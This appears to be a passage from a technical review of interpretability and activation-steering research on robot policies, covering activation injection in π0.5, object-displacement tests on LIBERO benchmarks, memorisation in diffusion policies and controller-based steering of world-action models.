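where a_A is the final action and ε_A the starting noise. Normally each correction depends on the current draft and the camera image. Once the saved activations replace the last layers, the corrections stay fixed at their recorded values. The injected run starts from its own noise ε_B, so it ends at

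ε_B + (a_A − ε_A) = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

If the two runs start from the same noise, the result is exactly a_A, which Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. The image of task B's scene then has no influence on the action. They reused the recorded noise on the UR10e for this reason, so the arm carried out the recorded commands. In the displaced-object test, those commands didn't adapt to the scene, which follows from how the edit works.

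The simulated runs did not match the noise. In two tests with fresh noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the action's length was 1.03. This probably explains why the injected actions in one experiment had an average cosine of only 0.55 with task A's, even though every episode counted as following task A. The override rate can be high despite large errors, as long as they average out.

The team's description of its random control implies that 1,614 of the 1,968 episodes behind the simulated figure of 99.6 percent came from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. In those episodes, the object from task A is still at its old position during task B, so an arm seeking the object and an arm repeating the old path would end up in the same place. Most of the sample therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

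The researchers also tried partial injection on seven pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, mixing the saved activations with the policy's live ones in different proportions. With a quarter of the mixture from the recording, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and task B succeeded in 19. With half, 34 of 35 followed task A and 3 succeeded. The live half was not enough to keep the arm on its own task, but the tasks in each pair again share a scene, so the test can't show whether the saved activations represent an object or a place.

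Grant and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not move the table, objects and cameras together, which would show whether the movement depends on positions in the workspace or on positions relative to the scene. They also tested whether scarce training data causes the effect by fine-tuning π0.5 on 10, 30 and 100 percent of the demonstrations. Injection overrode the task in 54 of 54 episodes at each amount. However, this test varied the number of demonstrations but not the variety of positions in them, and overwriting the last layers should replay the old commands however the policy was trained. They predict that more diverse data will lower the override rate, but the same problem applies unless they inject earlier in the network.

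### The goal and the movement

In models with a separate action expert, researchers can inject at an earlier point by changing what the expert reads from the vision-language model, without editing the expert itself. Grant and colleagues argue that in such models the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert produces the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the vision-language part. In failed runs, the arm reached for the wrong places after edits to the expert, and mostly stalled until time ran out after edits to the vision-language part.

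Restoring a missing goal gives better evidence than disrupting one. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6 percent of 50 rollouts on LIBERO-Goal. Injecting vision-language activations from runs with the proper instruction raised success to 80 percent. On LIBERO-Object, success rose from 22 to 70 percent. The smaller edits that made up for a missing instruction in π0.5 and X-VLA also worked on GR00T N1.5, raising successes from 3 to 93 in 100 episodes, and on SmolVLA, from 0 to 44 in 50.

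The probing evidence is weaker. The paper reports that a probe identified the task with 76.4 percent accuracy from π0.5's vision-language part and 62.6 percent from its expert, a gap of 14 points. But this compares the best vision-language layer with the expert's last layer. The gap is 10 points between the best layers of each part and about 6 points between their last layers. Both parts evidently contain information about the goal.

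Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar view of where the goal is set. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, they replaced everything π0.5's action expert reads from the vision-language model with a version computed from another task's starting image and instruction. They used 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the other task's object was also in the scene. The arm ended up nearer that object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. The arm never completed the other task, possibly because the replacement also removed the current camera view, leaving the action expert with a still image of the start.

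The claim about the goal therefore rests on two teams' edits to several models. The claim about movement is true partly by design, because only the expert outputs actions. The main safety question is whether, without intervention, the expert uses the camera to find the object or relies on a remembered position.

### Moving the objects in LIBERO

Grant and colleagues think policies with high LIBERO scores fail when someone moves the objects because the policies' movements are bound to coordinates. They base this on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, in which Zhou and colleagues found what they consider memorization. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on air at the usual spot. OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success when objects were more than 0.2 units from their usual positions, and π0.5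 did so at roughly 0.4.

Chen and colleagues found an error in the benchmark's released code. When a test changed the instruction, the policy still received the old one, while the simulator checked for the new goal. The error affects scores for reworded instructions and new goals, but not for moved objects. The table shows their results after the correction, each from 500 episodes. In the "swapped" tests, objects trade places, and in the "new goal" tests, the instruction asks for a different object or action.

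| Suite | π0.5, unchanged | π0.5, reworded | π0.5, swapped | π0.5, new goal | GR00T N1.7, unchanged | GR00T N1.7, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% |

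Both policies still work when a task is reworded, which leaves the old movement correct, but fail when the task requires a different movement. This agrees with Grant and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show that the policies repeat fixed coordinates. To find out what π0.5 does when it fails, Chen and colleagues watched 381 rollouts with targeted changes. In 69 percent, the arm carried out the original task, another familiar one or a mixture, and in 27 percent it followed the change at least approximately. The other 4 percent ended in incoherent movement.

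Three of these changes separate an object from its position. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm went to the target's old position in 25 of 30 rollouts and picked up the other object. When they swapped the objects and also moved the one now in the target's old place by 10 cm, the arm followed that wrong object to its new position and picked it up in all nine rollouts.

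So the unedited policy corrects its movement by sight, but it chooses roughly where to go from habit. Injection removed this correction, which is why the injected arm closed on empty air after shifts of 10 to 15 cm. Coordinate-bound replay therefore describes the injected arm well, but not π0.5 in normal operation. Choosing a place from habit is still a serious fault, because a robot that picks up whatever is in the cup's usual place could pick up something dangerous.

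Some failures may depend on the starting arrangement. On one long LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues found 25 consecutive random arrangements in which π0.5 failed every time, although it succeeded 23 and 20 times in the neighboring groups of 25. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed in all 25. OpenVLA-OFT solved 23 of them, so most are solvable. Three models failing on the same arrangements suggests a shared gap in the training data.

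How bad the collapse looks depends on the benchmark and the model. *Libra-VLA* (2026) says that LIBERO-Plus varies camera angles, lighting and textures as well as object layouts. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites average success on LIBERO-Plus of 85.7 percent for π0.5 and 83.9 percent for VLANeXt, another VLA. These averages include many changes that don't require a new movement, and hide failures on those that do. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports separate results for each of 22 changes on LIBERO-Goal, and X-VLA scored 0 percent on six of them and above 90 percent on ten.

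A policy can also avoid repeating the paths it saw in training. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a model that was trained on artificially varied data and bases its actions on a list of detected objects and their positions. To check this, the researchers left the scene unchanged but gave each object in the list another object's position. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. A policy that repeated its training paths would have kept succeeding, because the real objects had not moved.

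Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training data. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for a different movement, mostly by mirroring the scene, and trained on each original together with its counterpart. In simulation, this raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36 to 59 percent. They also trained policies for a physical UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations each. The policy trained on a single layout succeeded in all 40 attempts in that layout but in only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised success at new positions to 30 of 40, and also training on matching pairs raised it to 35.

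## Diffusion policies and world-action models

A diffusion policy generates an action chunk by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, as image generators do. It can control a robot without a language model, and many versions take only camera images and the robot's own state as input. World-action models also generate actions by removing noise, but they predict future camera images as well.

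### Removing noise in steps

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) is the source of the method most researchers build on. During training, a program takes an action chunk from a demonstration and adds random noise of a random strength. The network then learns to predict the added noise from the noisy chunk, the noise level and the current observation. At run time the policy starts from a chunk of pure noise and repeatedly applies

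xₖ₋₁ = α(xₖ − γ ε(O, xₖ, k) + n)

Here xₖ is the draft with k steps left, so x₀ is the finished chunk. O is the observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the draft, and n is a little fresh noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of n at each step. If α is 1, γ is 0.5 and n is zero, a draft value of 0.8 with a predicted noise of 0.4 becomes 0.6.

*RE4* (2026) lists the usual settings for a diffusion policy. The policy receives the last two observations, predicts 16 timesteps of movement and executes eight of them before predicting again. It trains with 100 noise levels but uses ten denoising steps at run time. For an arm with seven numbers per command, each prediction contains 112 numbers.

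A diffusion policy often has no tokens for words or objects. In a policy from *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026), image networks compress each camera's picture, and the results are combined with the robot's state in a single vector of 392 numbers. A U-Net, a convolutional network that shortens the sequence of timesteps and then restores its length, uses this vector as it removes the noise. Such a policy has no vocabulary, so researchers can't label its neurons by the words they promote.

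### Where a feature is and when to steer it

A language model normally makes one pass per token, so the token position is enough to locate an activation within a layer. A diffusion policy needs three indices, as π0.5's action expert does: the time in the task, the denoising step and the position in the chunk. With the usual settings, a layer that keeps all 16 positions produces 160 vectors per query over 10 denoising steps, and 4,000 vectors over a 200-timestep rollout with 25 queries.

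The denoising step matters because the policy's input changes from pure noise at the first step to almost the final movement at the last. An SAE trained on all the steps together has to cover this whole range, and some of its features may describe only how noisy the input is. Researchers also have to decide whether to average over positions in the action chunk. Averaging ruined π0.5's performance but hardly affected GR00T N1.5's diffusion transformer.

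A small calculation suggests why the timing of an edit matters. Suppose the demonstrations contain two movements for the same observation, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. Leaving out the scaling by α, the best possible estimate of the clean action from a draft x with noise of size σ is

â = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−(x − aᵢ)² / 2σ²)

For a draft of 0.4, the estimate is 0.48 when σ = 1 and almost exactly 0 when σ = 0.1. Early steps therefore blend the two movements, while late steps produce one or the other. If a late edit pushes the draft from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate is still almost 0, so the next step removes the push. An edit at the last step remains because no step follows it. A trained network only approximates this ideal, but the calculation suggests that the choice between movements happens before the final steps.

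*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, the meaning of an image emerges early in denoising and activation directions stay aligned through the middle and late steps, so one direction can serve for many steps. On π0.5, the conceptor of Miao and colleagues worked nearly as well with one matrix for all denoising steps as with a separate matrix for each. Whether this holds for small diffusion policies is an open question, since 112 numbers leave much less room than an image for a progression from coarse to fine.

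### Steering a world-action model

Hong and colleagues studied three world-action models on LIBERO's long tasks: Cosmos-Policy, DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA. Cosmos-Policy uses a single transformer to denoise the action chunk, the future robot state and the future camera images together. The other two have separate modules for video and action. The team tested three disturbances that make these models fail: a rotated camera, a different starting position of the gripper, and random noise in the camera images.

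They first checked whether a linear boundary could separate activations with and without the disturbance. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, such a boundary always exists, so they kept only the three directions along which the paired activations differed most. The two groups separated well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but poorly in LingBot-VA. Separation also varied between tasks, and only some groups of tasks shared a direction.

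Their steering method for Cosmos-Policy has four steps:

1. Run the model on matched pairs of inputs, such as a clean and a noisy image of the same scene, and record the activations in all 28 transformer blocks at five denoising steps. (For the gripper disturbance, the pairs contrast successful and failed rollouts.)
2. For each block and denoising step, find the 64 directions that best capture the differences within pairs. Describe each activation by its 64 coordinates, z, and average the differences to get a direction v from disturbed to clean.
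3. Approximate how a small change passes from one block to the next with a linear model.
4. Calculate in advance how strongly to correct each block, using the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering.

The linear model in the third step is

δzₗ₊₁ ≈ Aₗ δzₗ + Bₗ uₗ

where δzₗ is the deviation from the target at block l, uₗ is the edit added there, and the matrices Aₗ and Bₗ come from the block's derivatives. Hong and colleagues compared this approximation with the real activations after small random pushes, and the two stayed close in direction and size. Aₗ was also similar for different inputs, so they could compute it once and use it on other tasks.

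The regulator looks for edits that keep both the deviations and the edits themselves small. With a single block and a single coordinate, an error e and an edit u would cost q(e − u)² + ru². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = qe / (q + r)

If q and r are equal, the edit corrects half the error, and if r is nine times q, it corrects a tenth. With many blocks, the calculation works backward from the last one, so each edit accounts for how later blocks will change it. This gives a gain matrix K for each block, and the edit is K(β\* − v·z)v, where β\* is the desired strength along v. The edit is zero when the activation is already at the target. The value of r also grows during the rollout, so steering fades out.

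They compared this controller with adding a fixed multiple of the average difference. On Cosmos-Policy, they also compared it with a prompt that splits the task into subtasks. The table shows average success under each disturbance.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Prompt | Fixed vector | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera rotated | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
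| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 0.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7% | – | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | – | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera rotated | 48.0% | – | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0% | – | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | – | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Each Cosmos-Policy average comes from 150 rollouts and has a standard error of about four points. The gains against image noise are much larger than that error. The controller's gains of 11 to 13 points for the gripper and camera are only about twice the standard error of the difference, so they are probably real. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 41%" matches the fixed vector's average gain on image noise, not the controller's.

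The fixed vector works only in a narrow range of strengths. Under image noise, average success was 50.8 percent at a strength of 0.05, 67.4 percent at 0.1, 32.6 percent at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for the main comparison, so the fixed vector's result there is the best of eight strengths tried on the same five tasks. They also tuned the controller's settings, but they did so on one task per scene and then used those settings on the other tasks.

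The results cover favorable cases, because the researchers chose groups of tasks that appeared to share a direction. They say they know of no interpretable method for predicting which tasks share one. The success tables also don't compare the edit with a random vector or an ordinary image filter. Filtering out the noise before the image reaches the model might work as well as an edit inside the model.

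Good separation was associated with larger gains across tasks and models, so measuring it could be a quick test before steering a new model. It is less clear why some models separate better. DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA both have separate video and action modules, but only DiT4DiT could be steered well, so that design can't be the whole explanation.

The edits to Cosmos-Policy also work indirectly. According to the paper's appendix, the team steered every output of the blocks except the action chunk, so the correction could reach the arm only through the predicted images and robot state that the action chunk attends to. Lei and colleagues instead edited the same model's action tokens. Both approaches succeeded, which suggests that information about the movement is spread beyond the action positions.

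### A lookup table that matches a diffusion policy

Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and developers keep training them well past the point where the error on new data starts to rise. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a policy works by memorizing the action chunks in its training data, so that it finds the training image most similar to the current camera image and repeats the movement that went with it.

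The training objective makes this plausible. Almost every camera image in a small dataset occurs once, with one action chunk, so a large enough network gets the lowest loss by reproducing that chunk exactly. The loss doesn't determine what the policy should do for images that fall between the training images. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) builds diffusion policies without any training.

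To see what a trained policy does between its examples, He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, one for each cup position, leaving out a square in the middle of the workspace. They then put the cup between training positions, moved it through the empty square and out of the camera's view, added unfamiliar objects, and replaced one camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. They scored each movement by

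S = 1 − d(new, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest)

where d is the average distance between two paths, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the training paths closest to the new one. An exact repeat scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the new path is 1 cm from the nearest demonstration, and the next one is 10 cm from that, the score is 0.9.

The scores stayed close to 1 in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. When the cup was between training positions, the arm followed one of the four neighboring demonstrations instead of blending them. When the image was very unusual, such as a picture of a cat, the policy produced one or two default movements.

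The researchers then built an explicit lookup table. An encoder turns the two camera images and the hand's pose into a vector, and the program finds the most similar stored vector and replays the movement saved with it. If nothing is similar enough, it reports an unfamiliar scene. At the training positions, the diffusion policy and the table both succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. A simpler search for the most similar raw images succeeded in 63.3 percent of attempts.

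This comparison is narrow because replaying a demonstration is enough when the cup stands exactly where it stood in training. He and colleagues don't claim that the movements were effective in new situations. In their 2025 workshop version, they add two simulated benchmarks but say the table will probably not scale to large datasets.

A policy that repeats action chunks from its demonstrations can still produce behavior that looks new. *Diffusion Policy* describes a robot pushing a T-shaped block into place. When the researchers moved the block, the policy immediately started pushing from the opposite side, which they took as a hint that it can create new behavior. But a policy that looks up a new chunk every few timesteps could do the same if some demonstration included a push from that side.

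Denoising alone doesn't cause memorization. He and colleagues trained a large network on points from a star-shaped curve, and it reproduced only the training points when given 20 but filled in the whole star when given 100,000. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the study, compares three policies on the same robot data. The diffusion policy memorized movements, while a transformer policy without diffusion interpolated between them but handled unfamiliar scenes badly. GR00T, which also removes noise in steps but has extensive pretraining, interpolated and handled unfamiliar scenes well. The amount and variety of data seem to matter more than how the policy generates its actions.

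The denoising steps may matter less for performance than researchers assumed. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2026) found that a policy trained by regression, which refines its output only twice, essentially matched flow-based policies on common benchmarks. Such a policy would also be easier to interpret, because it has two refinement steps to examine instead of ten.

### Looking for concepts in a memorizing policy

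In the cup experiment, each demonstration has its own cup position, so a probe could read the position accurately from activations that only identify which demonstration the policy is repeating. To check, a researcher would have to test the probe with the cup between training positions. If the probe's output changes smoothly while the arm keeps jumping from one demonstration to another, the network represents the position but doesn't use it to adjust the arm's movement smoothly. He and colleagues measured only the movements, so their results don't rule this out.

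An SAE trained on such a policy would probably find many features specific to single demonstrations, like the memorized features in VLAs. The part of the policy that determines which training image counts as similar would be more interesting to study, because it has to ignore some differences, such as shadows, and respond to others, such as the cup's position.

Steering should also behave differently in a memorizing policy. Strengthening an edit might have no effect until the policy suddenly switches to another stored movement. A large random edit could trigger one of the default movements, which would look smooth and purposeful. A researcher would therefore need to use random vectors as a control and compare the steered path with the demonstrations.

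Hardly anyone has tried these tools on diffusion policies without a language model. Hong and colleagues note that interpretability research on large robot models has concentrated on VLAs. The clearest exception is Miao and colleagues' test on Diffusion Policy, in which SAE steering and their conceptor both raised success rates in simulated kitchens. Success rates can't show whether those gains came from better movements or from better choices among memorized ones.

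*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), the nearest other case, steers a team of robots by training a small second policy with reinforcement learning while keeping the original controller and an SAE fixed. At every timestep, the second policy uses the robot's state, its teammates' positions and the controller's activations to decide how to change a few chosen SAE features. It sends no motor commands itself. The method needs a set of features relevant to the wanted behavior but not a name for each one, so it could suit a diffusion policy whose features have no obvious names. However, the study does not describe its controller as a diffusion policy, and applying the method to one would also require handling the denoising steps.
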